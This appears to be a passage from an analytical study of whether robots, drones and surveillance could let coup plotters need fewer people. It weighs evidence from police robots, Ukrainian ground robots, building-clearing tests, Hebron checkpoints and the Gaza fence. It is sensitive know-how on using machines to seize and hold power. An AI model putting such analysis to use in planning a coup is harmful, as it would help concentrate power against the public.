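Police usually want a suspect alive, so their robots come closer to detaining people than military robots do. In September 2024, a man in Lubbock, Texas, barricaded himself in a hotel room and threw a sheet over the bomb-squad robot that had come to the window. The operator shook the sheet off and released tear gas into the room. When the man crawled out through the broken window, the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. A police tactical team then moved in and took him to an ambulance, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. The standoff lasted nearly two hours, even though it involved only one man, who had no guards.

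In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police sent in Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Officers followed with tear gas, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a magnet on a drone to pull a knife from the hand of a suspect hiding in a garage. In *Robot Police Officers* (2026), Schneier calls this a small step towards robot police. His readers were less impressed because the man in the video didn't move or tighten his grip.

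In the largest deployment of police robots in these reports, nearly 50 wheeled robots direct traffic and warn riders without helmets in about eight Chinese cities, according to the manufacturer's figures in Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). They use no physical force and work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control.

Chinese firms showed humanoid robots meant for riot control and law enforcement at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Such exhibits show what companies hope to sell, but they are little evidence of whether the robots could hold on to an adult who wants to get away.

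The best evidence on handling bodies comes from care robotics. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, had a humanoid lift a medical mannequin from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and put it down without human help, which they believe is a first. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, perhaps a fifth of an adult's weight, and the robot can carry about 35 kilograms at most. During the demonstration it replayed movements worked out in simulation, so it could not have adjusted to a person who struggled.

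In simulation, the software coped with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the body's chest, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms, and learned to hold the body more tightly. The shoves were meant to imitate spasms and tremors, but a prisoner pushes where the grip is weakest and may bite, kick or grab at the robot's cables. When Miller and colleagues removed their additions to the training method, the simulated robot often threw the person or lifted them by the head or one thigh.

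Strength is probably an easier problem than holding a person firmly without hurting them. *Loop closure grasping* (2025) reports tests of soft robotic loops that grow beneath a body, using a mannequin of 79.4 kilograms, about the weight of an adult. *Bi-manual Stabilization of the Cervical Spine for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) deals with a robot that keeps a patient's neck still by gripping their head, though the patient isn't trying to pull free. Its designers want as much grip as possible while keeping the pressure at each point of contact below 1.3 megapascals, and they compare bare robot hands with soft pads to find a compromise.

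No police force is known to have used a robot to search and handcuff a resisting adult, so for now people have to do it. If the Korean squads are a guide, detaining one leader might take only a handful of people, while detaining a dozen politicians at the same time would take dozens. Robots could replace some of the armed guards surrounding an arrest, but each person making the arrest would still be face to face with the prisoner and could refuse to go through with it.

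### Keeping a prisoner for days

Plotters can avoid much of the handling by confining a leader at home, as Niger's guard did with Bazoum. Machines look more useful for this kind of guarding. In Ukraine a robot with a machine gun reportedly held one position for about 45 days, and watching a few doors is simpler. Cameras and remote locks already let prisons use fewer guards. If two people must always be on duty, guarding one prisoner in eight-hour shifts takes at least six people. Plotters with good cameras and locks might need only two or three, to bring in food and medicine.

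Using cameras to reduce the number of guards matters because guards can change their minds and help the prisoner. When Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez in April 2002, the military leadership announced that he had resigned. Chávez wrote a note denying it, and a soldier smuggled it out. Members of the presidential guard retook the palace, and Chávez was back in office within about two days.

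Captors also have to cut the prisoner off from the outside world, and Bazoum's captors did this badly. About a week after the coup, *The Washington Post* published an article in which he described himself as a hostage and asked for foreign help. A person in the room can easily take away a telephone, but no robot has been shown to search a house, or its occupants, for a hidden one.

### Killing instead of detaining

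A drone can't handcuff a president, but it could kill one. Would that let a plotter do without the people on the spot?

Plotters killed leaders in Iraq in 1958 and Liberia in 1980 and went on to rule for years, but they also had soldiers on the ground. After killing President Tolbert of Liberia, Samuel Doe's men rounded up senior officials and shot 13 of them on a beach ten days later, so even a coup that began with a killing still needed arrests and guards.

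A leader who is captured rather than killed can still sign a resignation, which gives judges, civil servants and foreign governments a reason to treat the new rulers as lawful. The leader can also order a loyal unit to stand down, and the unit may obey even if it would ignore the same order from anyone else. While a president is alive but out of reach, the deputy may also hesitate to take over.

Plotters can't count on any of this. Mikhail Gorbachev refused to hand over his powers in August 1991, and Bazoum refused to resign. A living leader is also a rival claimant whom loyalists can try to free, as Chávez's did. Killing the leader removes that rival permanently, which is the best argument for the objection.

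Killing a leader does not remove the office. In April 1996 a Russian guided missile killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the president of breakaway Chechnya. His vice-president took over, and that August Chechen fighters recaptured the capital, Grozny. When American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, an interim council took charge, and within two weeks the clerics responsible for the succession had chosen his son Mojtaba.

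Foreign or outside forces carried out both of those strikes, with no one in the government ready to take over, so they are a poor guide to what a conspiracy of insiders could do. But both strikes and the Maduro operation, which took its target alive, show that a government can survive the loss of its leader. After his capture, Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president within days, and most of the government stayed in place.

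Rwanda is closer to the case of insiders. On 6 April 1994 missiles brought down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, killing him. Who fired them is still disputed, but soldiers on the ground determined who replaced the president. The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, planned to address the country on the radio the next morning. Soldiers, including presidential guards, surrounded her home and killed her before she could, and hardliners formed a new government as the genocide began.

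A remote killing could spare plotters the need for people to arrest and guard one leader. They would still have to secure buildings and roads, control crowds and deal with the rest of the army. The killing could also make it harder to recruit people for those tasks. An officer told that the president is going into protective custody can go along with it for a few hours and see what happens, while a drone pilot ordered to kill the president knows what the order means. Opponents who would otherwise have waited might also act against the plotters, because they could no longer hope for a negotiated end.

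Killing leaders suits a self-coup even less. A leader who shuts down a legislature usually claims to be defending the constitution and needs officials to keep treating the leader's orders as lawful. Arrests can pass for law enforcement for a while, especially if the leader has accused the prisoners of treason. Drone strikes on the speaker of parliament and the head of the opposition would be much harder to explain to the police and soldiers whose obedience the leader still needs.

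## Taking and holding buildings

A plotter who has removed the president still needs the buildings the president governed from. "Taking" a building can mean destroying it, clearing it, denying it to others or occupying it, and machines in Ukraine have progressed much further on some of these tasks than on others.

| Job | Finished when | What machines have done in Ukraine | When a coup needs it |
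|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Nobody can use the place | Blown up dugouts, bunkers and buildings many times | Rarely, because plotters usually want the building intact |
| Clearing | No opponent is left in any room | Killed or forced out everyone in a few small positions | When guards, ministers or lawmakers are already inside |
| Denying | Opponents can't get in or use it | Held one road junction for about 45 days, with breaks | When lawmakers or loyalists are trying to get in |
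| Occupying | Its offices do what the new holder wants | Nothing comparable | At ministries, the central bank, the election commission |

In 1980, soldiers had to keep lawmakers out of the South Korean parliament, while in 2024 they had to remove lawmakers who were already inside. This helps explain why 98 soldiers were enough in 1980 and about 280 were too few in 2024. Neither Chun Doo-hwan nor Yoon Suk Yeol wanted the Assembly to do any work, so neither had to keep it running. Yoon did want something from the election commission, and his troops went there to seize its servers.

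A leader attempting a self-coup has an easier task than a colonel attempting a coup, because the leader already runs the ministries and mostly needs to stop a parliament or a court from working. The colonel has to get a whole government to start taking new orders.

### What the mission totals count

Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026, more than 25,000 in August, and 31,398 in October, over four times the January figure. The monthly figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) add up to about 171,000 for the first ten months of the year.

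Nearly all of this work is carrying supplies or wounded soldiers. Farrell writes that the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, and Ukrinform describes all 31,398 missions in October as either supply or the evacuation of wounded soldiers. In June the defence ministry said that robots had carried out more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions that year, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. The ministry's total for missions up to the end of May was 49,630, so very few can have been anything else. UNITED24 Media puts the number of assaults by robots with gun turrets in the dozens, compared with roughly 111,000 missions up to the end of August, and even a hundred assaults would be less than 0.1 percent of that total.

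Units have a reason to log every run because each one earns them points to spend on equipment in an online military marketplace. Government specialists verify the entries, but the military logs only successful missions, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the totals. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough ground keep robots from arriving four times out of five.

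Robots carry so much of Ukraine's food and ammunition because Russian drones destroy ordinary vehicles near the front. Plotters in a capital city could move supplies by van, so the missions relevant to a coup are the few in which robots fought for a position.

### Positions taken without infantry

President Zelenskyy announced on 13 April 2026 that machines alone had taken a Russian position, but he didn't say which one. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* pointed to an operation by the National Guard's Khartiia brigade, apparently the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. The Independent's *How land robots are transforming the Ukraine-Russia war* (2026) and Defense One linked the claim to the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region, presumably meaning the capture of a dugout whose two surviving defenders surrendered in the summer of 2025. Either operation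 took place at least nine months before the announcement.

If Zelenskyy meant the dugout, infantry still had to take the prisoners and move in, but the operation was a real achievement. The New York Times' *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* reports that the Ukrainian army had already lost soldiers trying to storm that trench. Zelenskyy also had a reason to promote Ukrainian systems, since he hoped to export them or trade them for weapons. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered his statement mainly a PR move.

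Later cases make the general claim easier to believe, whichever operation Zelenskyy had in mind. In early May 2026, National Guard troops near Kupiansk used drones and ground robots to clear a fortified Russian position without sending soldiers onto the battlefield, according to *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming battlefield platforms* (UNITED24 Media).

The attack that comes closest to fighting over buildings took place that summer. On 14 July Gwara Media (2026) reported that the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment had attacked two houses where five Russian soldiers were hiding. The regiment used two ground robots with machine guns, supported by FPV drones, and said it killed all five without infantry. BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* describes what seems to be the same attack, north of Dobropillya in the Donetsk region, though it doesn't name the regiment.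 The Russians had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and could have expected gunfire from nearby troops to warn them of a counterattack, but operators attacked from a distance with three aerial drones and two ground robots.

Neither account describes a robot going indoors. The attack cleared the houses by killing everyone in them, which was acceptable because all five occupants were enemy soldiers. Ukrainian troops could presumably walk in afterwards, since the houses stood behind their own lines. In a parliament, the same method would kill lawmakers, staff and journalists along with any guards.

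Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, the robot unit that attacked the Kharkiv dugout. He told Tucha (2026), in the interview *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that destroying a dugout and the infantry in it takes up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sends two robots loaded with explosives instead. In nine months NC13 carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes.

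The unit says its robots saved 6,000 lives, by which Zinkevych means 6,000 people it would otherwise have sent. At eight people per strike, 400 strikes would account for only about 3,200, so the figure must include other missions. It probably also counts the same soldiers repeatedly, since one infantryman could have gone on dozens of these missions. The robots therefore probably replaced far fewer than 6,000 soldiers.

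All of this is strong evidence that machines can destroy a position. They can destroy buildings too. The Lowy Institute reports that in January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines in an attack on Russians sheltering in a building.

Destruction has occasionally been useful in a struggle for power. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia dissolved the parliament, which the constitution did not allow him to do. On 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building, which frightened the defenders, and they surrendered that afternoon. Armed drones could now deliver that kind of fire, but officers of the Alpha special forces unit, who had been reluctant to storm the building, went in and negotiated the surrender by talking with the defenders.

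### The robot that held a junction

In the summer of 2025 NC13 used a single robot, a DevDroid TW 12.7, to guard a contested road junction for about 45 days. The robot is roughly the size of a lawnmower and carries a heavy machine gun. Aerial drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, reports that the robot's fire stopped every Russian attempt to break through and that Ukraine lost nobody.

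The robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Particle.news' *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days* adds that the crew pulled it back for about four hours each time. That adds up to about 90 hours away, or a twelfth of the period. Zinkevych said that only the robot was present at the position, so it is unclear what guarded the junction while it was away.

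Particle.news also relays the unit's statement that the robot replaced three to six soldiers, and that the Russians never hit or even detected it. This makes the result weaker evidence that a robot can hold a place under attack. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) reports that the enemy will quickly destroy a stationary robot unless it is dug in. Soldiers can hide a robot in a tree line, but not outside a parliament, where everyone in the square would see it.

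Armed robots are nevertheless best at denying ground, and Ukrainska Pravda found them most valuable in defence. An operator sets an angle for the gun turret to watch. The turret sweeps back and forth automatically, follows anything that moves or gives off heat, and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. One operator can cover three or four sectors from a shelter. A plotter could likewise use fewer people to hold a government building, because it usually has only a few entrances.

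Guarding a building with armed turrets depends on being willing to shoot whoever comes. During South Korea's martial law in 2024, police buses blocked the gates of the National Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed the fence. A turret would have detected them, and its operator could then have shouted through a loudspeaker, called for help or opened fire with a machine gun. A soldier at the fence could also have stood in the way or pulled someone back down. Few operators would shoot an unarmed lawmaker in front of cameras, and a lawmaker who knows that may keep climbing.

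The machine gun also needs people nearby. If a round jams, someone usually has to clear it in person, although manufacturers have begun to fit remote reloading systems. Driving and firing shake bolts loose, so crews check the robot after every mission.

### Stairs, doors and lost signals

None of the attacks in Ukraine described so far involved searching a large building. Reuters reported in September 2026, after visiting NC13, that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives as one reason that most military ground robots use wheels or tracks, because these are cheap and simple to repair, while infantry can climb, jump and wade.

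Four-legged robots can already climb ordinary staircases. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks they are much more likely than humanoid robots to reach the front, according to BBC Science Focus. The Ukrainian army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

The most demanding public test of robots searching an unfamiliar enclosed space was the final of the Subterranean Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2021. Teams sent robots into a course of tunnels, caves and mocked-up urban rooms. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including mobile phones and heated mannequins, and to report the position of each to within five metres. One person supervised all of a team's robots. The two best teams both used legged robots and found 23 objects each.

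Finding 23 of 40 objects is a good result for mapping an unknown place under one person's supervision, but it would be a failure in clearing a building. The robots missed 17 objects, and unlike mannequins, people can move to another room when they hear a robot coming. Robots have improved since 2021, but clearing a building requires a result close to 100 percent, because one hidden armed guard is enough to make it unsafe.

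Robots have become better at opening doors. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot with an arm had opened and walked through doors in 95 percent of its trials, working out whether to push or pull. At that rate, it would get through 20 doors in a row without a failure only about 36 percent of the time ($0.95^{20}$), though it could try again after a failure. In late 2025 a team that included Nvidia researchers trained a humanoid to open doors using ordinary cameras, and it was up to 31.7 percent faster than people steering the same robot. Both robots were opening doors that only needed correct handling. A door that is locked or blocked with furniture needs force, and the explosives that Ukraine's robots carry are poorly suited to entering a room when someone inside must be kept alive.

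Small drones don't have to climb stairs, and American police already fly them inside buildings. One model, the Lemur 2 from the company Brinc, can stay in the air for about 20 minutes. It draws a floor plan with a laser scanner and lets its pilot talk to the people it finds. A drone like this can show its pilot that someone is sitting in an office, which would spare soldiers some dangerous searching, but it can't look inside a locked cabinet or take a pistol out of a drawer.

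A remotely operated robot also has to stay connected to its operator. Tollast credits Starlink, the satellite internet service, with making attacks like the one near Dobropillya possible. A Starlink terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so a robot that relies on one can fire at a house from outside but will lose its connection indoors. Ordinary radio fades behind concrete walls. RAND notes that a fibre-optic cable resists jamming but limits the robot's range and can break. Inside a building, the cable can also catch on doors, and people can easily cut it. Some teams in the DARPA challenge had their robots drop small radio relays as they moved, which keeps the link working unless someone removes a relay.

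A robot that could search by itself wouldn't need the link. So far, autonomy in Ukraine's robots is mostly limited to narrower tasks. Even the one that drove almost 20 kilometres by itself followed a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand. Someone could scan a ministry too, but the staff could make the scan out of date by pushing a filing cabinet across a doorway.

In some respects a government building is easier for a robot than the front line. The streets outside are paved and free of mines. Many public buildings have lifts and wheelchair ramps, and their wireless networks may reach every floor. Mud and enemy drones cause the four-in-five failure rate that the Ukrainian officer described, so that rate is a poor guide to how often a robot would reach the front door of a finance ministry. Its difficulties would begin once it was inside and had to deal with people.

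### A trench and a ministry

In a trench on the Ukrainian front, the operator can usually assume that anyone who appears is an enemy soldier and may shoot them unless they surrender. A turret that follows heat and movement works well there. In a ministry, heat and movement don't distinguish a bodyguard in a plain suit from a night cleaner, a visiting ambassador or the official who knows how to pay the army.

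Manufacturers say they are working on telling people apart. Since 2022, the Israeli company Elbit Systems has advertised Lanius, a 1.25-kilogram drone that flies for about seven minutes and that the company says can map a building and sort the people inside into threats and non-threats. Such software could probably spot a rifle in someone's hands. Recognizing that an armed guard would put his rifle down if someone he trusted asked him to is much harder, and it matters more to a plotter who wants to take the building without a fight.

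Even a perfect clearance could leave the new holder worse off, because an empty finance ministry can't pay salaries. The occupier wants most of the staff to keep working and a few to be gone, and needs someone at the entrance who can tell them apart. Someone also has to find the official with the authority to sign, and notice if the accounts department has quietly stopped processing orders.

Human soldiers also often fail to gain control of a government by occupying its buildings. In March 1920 troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist official, marched into Berlin and occupied the government district while the elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank would not pay out money on his authority. A general strike shut down much of the country. Kapp gave up after four days, while his soldiers still held the buildings.

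The number of people needed to guard a ministry may be a poor guide to the number needed to run it. Plotters who replaced every sentry with a machine would still need officials to cooperate, and those officials could refuse, as German officials did during the Kapp Putsch of 1920. Robots might change how exposed officials feel when they refuse. An official can argue with a young soldier in the corridor or see that he is nervous, but cannot tell from looking at a turret whether its operator is just as nervous.

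### Forecasts of a smaller infantry

Some Ukrainian commanders expect machines to take over much of what infantry does. According to the Lowy Institute, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, has argued that units that use ground robots well could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. In September he told Reuters that infantry now performs 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. His corps was aiming to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of the year.

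Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has set more spectacular goals. In September 2026 he launched a private effort he calls the Army of Robots. According to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), he wants a humanoid to strike a Russian soldier within six months. Within a year, he wants robots and drones to take a position together under shared algorithms, with no infantry in the assault. The second goal sounds like what Zelenskyy had already announced in April, but people steered the machines in those earlier attacks, so the difference is presumably the shared algorithms. The humanoids would start by reloading a machine gun, changing a battery and installing a sensor. Robots that could do those jobs reliably would remove some of the reasons people had to service the robot at the junction.

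RAND expects robots to make their greatest difference in support roles for the foreseeable future. The Atlantic Council argues that when small groups of Russians push into a town, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear and hold the ground. It cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, who says robots already take people off the front line but current technology can't replace them at scale. Some serving officers agree. MyJoyOnline quotes a Major Afanasiev as saying that infantry can't be replaced but needs support from robots. In November 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of one of Ukraine's main army groupings, said that a robot can take over some of a soldier's functions but can't replace the soldier, and that the army is still far from exhausting the possibilities.

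These views conflict less than they seem to, because an army could replace 80 percent of its infantry and still need the other 20 percent. Zinkevych told The Independent, in *Ukraine's land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*, that he wants infantry to become "a highly specialised force focused on what UGVs cannot perform". The disagreement is about how soon this will happen and how many people will be left.

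The best recent evidence comes from Biletskyi's own corps. Its offensive near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, Operation Vivaldi, recaptured 176 square kilometres, according to Tucha. During the operation, NC13 used aerial drones to drop explosive robots. The robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers. Soldiers then rode in on armoured trucks to hold the ground, as Axe (2026) reports in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. A few weeks later, an assault near Lyman by 28 armed robots without infantry failed. Near the end of the year, Biletskyi, who had made the boldest forecast, still relied on infantry to hold the ground his robots had helped to take.

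Protecting the operator also matters much more to Ukraine than to a plotter. RAND points out that remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but it keeps the operator alive when the robot is destroyed. That is reason enough for a country short of soldiers to buy tens of thousands of robots. A plotter worries less about casualties than about people refusing orders or leaking the plan.

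Biletskyi's forecast cuts of 30 and 80 percent would reduce the 98 soldiers who occupied the Korean parliament in 1980 to 69 and 20, respectively. Both forecasts probably overstate how many soldiers machines could replace in a building with people in it, because they come from a front where much of the infantry's work is watching and shooting. The plotters would also have to trust the machines' operators, although one operator might cover several doors.

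## Running checkpoints and roadblocks

Plotters who hold a ministry can lose it within the hour if a loyal battalion arrives, so they usually put roadblocks on the main routes into the capital. Checkpoints nearer the centre let them control who gets in, such as lawmakers going to a vote or a minister trying to reach a television studio.

To delay a battalion, the people at a checkpoint have to stop armed troops who may outnumber them. Controlling access also requires them to sort thousands of civilians. The plotters want to let most of these civilians through, because people who can't get to work or to hospital have a reason to turn against whoever closed the road.

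At a full checkpoint, people or machines stop each vehicle, identify the people in it, decide whether they may pass, search some of them, and turn back or detain a few.

| Function | What a machine does alone | What a distant operator does | What someone must do on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Lowers a barrier | Gives orders through a loudspeaker, fires a warning shot | Deals with a driver who goes around or through the barrier |
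| Identifying | Reads number plates, compares faces with a database | Checks doubtful matches | Gets hidden passengers to show themselves |
| Deciding | Applies a fixed list | Rules on exceptions | Little, unless the case turns on something a camera misses |
| Searching | Scans a vehicle that drives through a scanner | Studies the images | Opens bags, looks under seats, pats people down |
| Turning back or detaining | Keeps the barrier down | Orders the driver to leave | Handcuffs people, moves a car whose driver refuses |

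### Face recognition in Hebron

Some of the most heavily automated checkpoints are in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. About 33,000 Palestinians and some 800 Israeli settlers live in the part of the city that Israel's army controls. Palestinians there need to pass through Checkpoint 56 to reach work, schools and doctors. In 2022 they began to encounter a face recognition system called Red Wolf at the checkpoint, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023).

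A person enters through a turnstile and stands in front of cameras. The software compares the face with a database of Palestinians and shows the result to a soldier. An Israeli commander who served there said that a regular visitor is "already lit green for me" before showing any papers. If the software doesn't recognise someone, the soldier can match the face to an identity card, and the software will recognise that person next time. One battalion held a competition to add the most names.

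Red Wolf therefore does most of the identifying and at least prepares the decision about who may pass. Amnesty International warns that the system could make that decision on its own, but the soldiers describe a person at the screen. The army did not discuss such details, saying only that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

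Soldiers still do the physical work. A Palestinian activist told Amnesty International that while he was guiding a tour in June 2022, a soldier scanned his face with a phone app, then detained him and bound his hands with plastic cuffs.

The technology at Hebron's checkpoints does not seem to have reduced the number of soldiers. One resident remembered crossing a checkpoint years earlier that was the size of a container and had two soldiers in it. In 2019 the army gave Checkpoint 56 new screening systems and permanent staffing. But Israel was trying to tighten its control over Palestinians, so Hebron is poor evidence of how few soldiers a checkpoint needs.

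In the autumn of 2022 the army also put a remotely operated launcher above a checkpoint on Hebron's Shuhada Street. It can drive people away from the checkpoint with tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, but it can't search their bags. VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* describes it as a pilot project for dispersing crowds. The army installed two similar launchers over the Al-Aroub refugee camp. Their software tracks targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), and Israel says they save both Israeli and Palestinian lives.

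Israel has since ordered a light remote weapon station to mount on dozens more platforms, according to All Israel News' *IDF expands deployment of AI-powered SMASH Hopper defense systems*. In December 2024 Israeli Army Radio reported plans for dozens of towers with lethal remote-controlled guns at settlement entrances and other key points in the West Bank. A reconnaissance unit was to operate them, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. But the army still used soldiers to control more roads, despite its years of experience with these systems. After a deadly shooting in July 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered more troops into the West Bank, along with additional checkpoints.

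### Border gates and robots

Airports are where machines most often let people through without an officer's decision. Britain's Border Force has used automated gates since 2008 and has more than 270 of them. A gate reads the chip in a passport, compares the stored photograph with the traveller's face, and opens if they match. Officers supervise the gates and question anyone the gates reject. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault shut the gates across the country for several hours, and long queues formed at the officers' desks.

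Automated passport gates at airports need few staff because travellers cooperate with them. Travellers have their passports ready, want the machine to recognise them, and know that police are nearby. But a lawmaker trying to get past a coup's checkpoint has good reasons to hide his face or take another street.

China already uses robots to direct traffic and is also trying them at its borders. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, to supply humanoid robots for a trial at border crossings with Vietnam. UBTech said their tasks would include guiding travellers, patrolling and carrying goods. Border officers would presumably still decide who may cross.

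The robot that guarded a Ukrainian road junction for about 45 days came closer to running an armed roadblock. But its operator could treat anyone who approached as an enemy and had no traffic to let through. No public report describes a robot or drone running a checkpoint where it had to sort ordinary traffic.

### Guns that guard a closed line

Most armed sentry machines guard a line that nobody may cross. Anyone there is a suspect, so the machines don't need to identify people and have little to decide.

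South Korea has tried such machines on its border with the North, where it installed unmanned guard towers in 2010, according to StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026). Samsung had already developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, that could ask an approaching person for a password. Another Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, can lock onto a target three kilometres away, but Army Technology could not confirm that the army had deployed it on the border. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) classes it as a robotic sentry weapon. The gun's manufacturer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards, so a person had to authorise each use.

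People still guard that border sixteen years after the first unmanned towers. Hwang (2026) reports in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* that the army plans to create brigades dedicated to guarding it. The army expects to rely more on AI for surveillance as the number of conscripts falls, so the new brigades may well need fewer soldiers than today's border units.

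In October 2026 the army's chief of staff also proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, after a land mine injured three soldiers. Officials are studying how to do this safely because a machine could cross the demarcation line by accident (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*). Soldiers who stray over the line can also cause a crisis, but they can realise their mistake and explain themselves.

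### The Gaza fence

Israel trusted remote guns far more along its barrier with Gaza, where it introduced them in 2008. Towers with heavy machine guns stood every few hundred yards. When sensors detected someone near the fence, a soldier in a control room decided whether to fire. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a control room at Nahal Oz, where soldiers watched screens around the clock and controlled a gun a couple of miles away.

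The operators had to judge whether people were a threat. Rotem Horowitz, who watched the camera feeds for two years, told PBS's *Failure at the Fence* that soldiers had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before shooting at anyone. If someone only came close, they usually fired nearby to scare the person away.

On the morning of 7 October 2023, more than a thousand Hamas fighters attacked the barrier between Gaza and Israel. Drones dropped explosives on gun and communication towers, and snipers shot out cameras. The Israeli army counted 29 breaches, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), and the barrier had largely failed about ten minutes into the assault. The attackers killed around 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages.

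The guns had several weaknesses that would also matter in a city. The former intelligence officer Avner Barnea pointed out in Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* that everyone could see where the guns were. The whole area depended on one command system, and Dany Tirza, who once ran the army's fence administration, told PBS that Hamas cut it. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports that few soldiers stood behind the fence, partly because the army had moved forces to the West Bank and partly because it relied on the barrier instead.

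The guns that kept working, however, were effective. One operator killed at least ten attackers trying to storm the village of Netiv HaAsara, according to an army inquiry described in Ynetnews' *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. Elsewhere, a lookout used a remote machine gun to kill attackers fleeing towards Gaza in a stolen military vehicle, according to Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists*. Soldiers on the spot did worse at Netiv HaAsara, where three attackers flew in on paragliders and killed 17 civilians even though 37 soldiers were in or around the village.

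The operator there had four guns but only one working control station, and so could fire only one gun at a time. A plot that relied on one person to cover several roads would have the same problem if loyalists arrived on two of them at once.

Accounts also differ on what the fence was meant to do. One senior officer said its builders meant it to delay attackers by only 15 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post. Another said that two robots patrolled the barrier when journalists came and otherwise did nothing. The defence ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives. A 15-minute delay helps a defender with soldiers ready to respond, but plotters who used machines because they had too few soldiers would have few to send.

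### Three hundred vehicles an hour

Suppose a checkpoint on a city road handles 300 vehicles an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and that 2 percent of them need a physical search or an argument settled in person. That makes six interventions an hour:

$$300 \times 0.02 = 6$$

If each difficult case takes two people ten minutes, six cases will keep one pair busy for a full hour. Difficult cases don't arrive at even intervals, so the post needs a second pair, for a total of four people on duty, to keep the queue from growing.

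Without machines, the post also needs people to check the other vehicles. At 30 seconds each, 300 checks an hour take 150 minutes of work, which requires three people and brings the post to seven per shift. Cameras and an automatic barrier could replace those three, but someone would have to monitor the system remotely. Ten posts would need 70 people per shift without machines, 50 if each post had its own remote operator, and 44 if one operator could watch three posts.

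These savings depend on the software making few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 294 vehicles, interventions would rise from six an hour to about nine. The assumed 2 percent could also be far too low on the night of a coup, when frightened drivers argue and some passengers are hiding. At 5 percent there would be 15 interventions an hour, too many for two pairs to handle.

A post that only has to close the road needs almost none of this work. Concrete blocks can close it without anyone identifying drivers or searching cars, and a parked bus works nearly as well, as the police cordon in Seoul showed. The plotters need people there only if someone tries to move the obstacle or if they want to let some vehicles through. They probably will want to, because a closed road also stops ambulances and their own vehicles.

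Machines save the most labour at checkpoints that sort traffic, but those checkpoints still need several people each. A closed road can be left for a while without people or robots.

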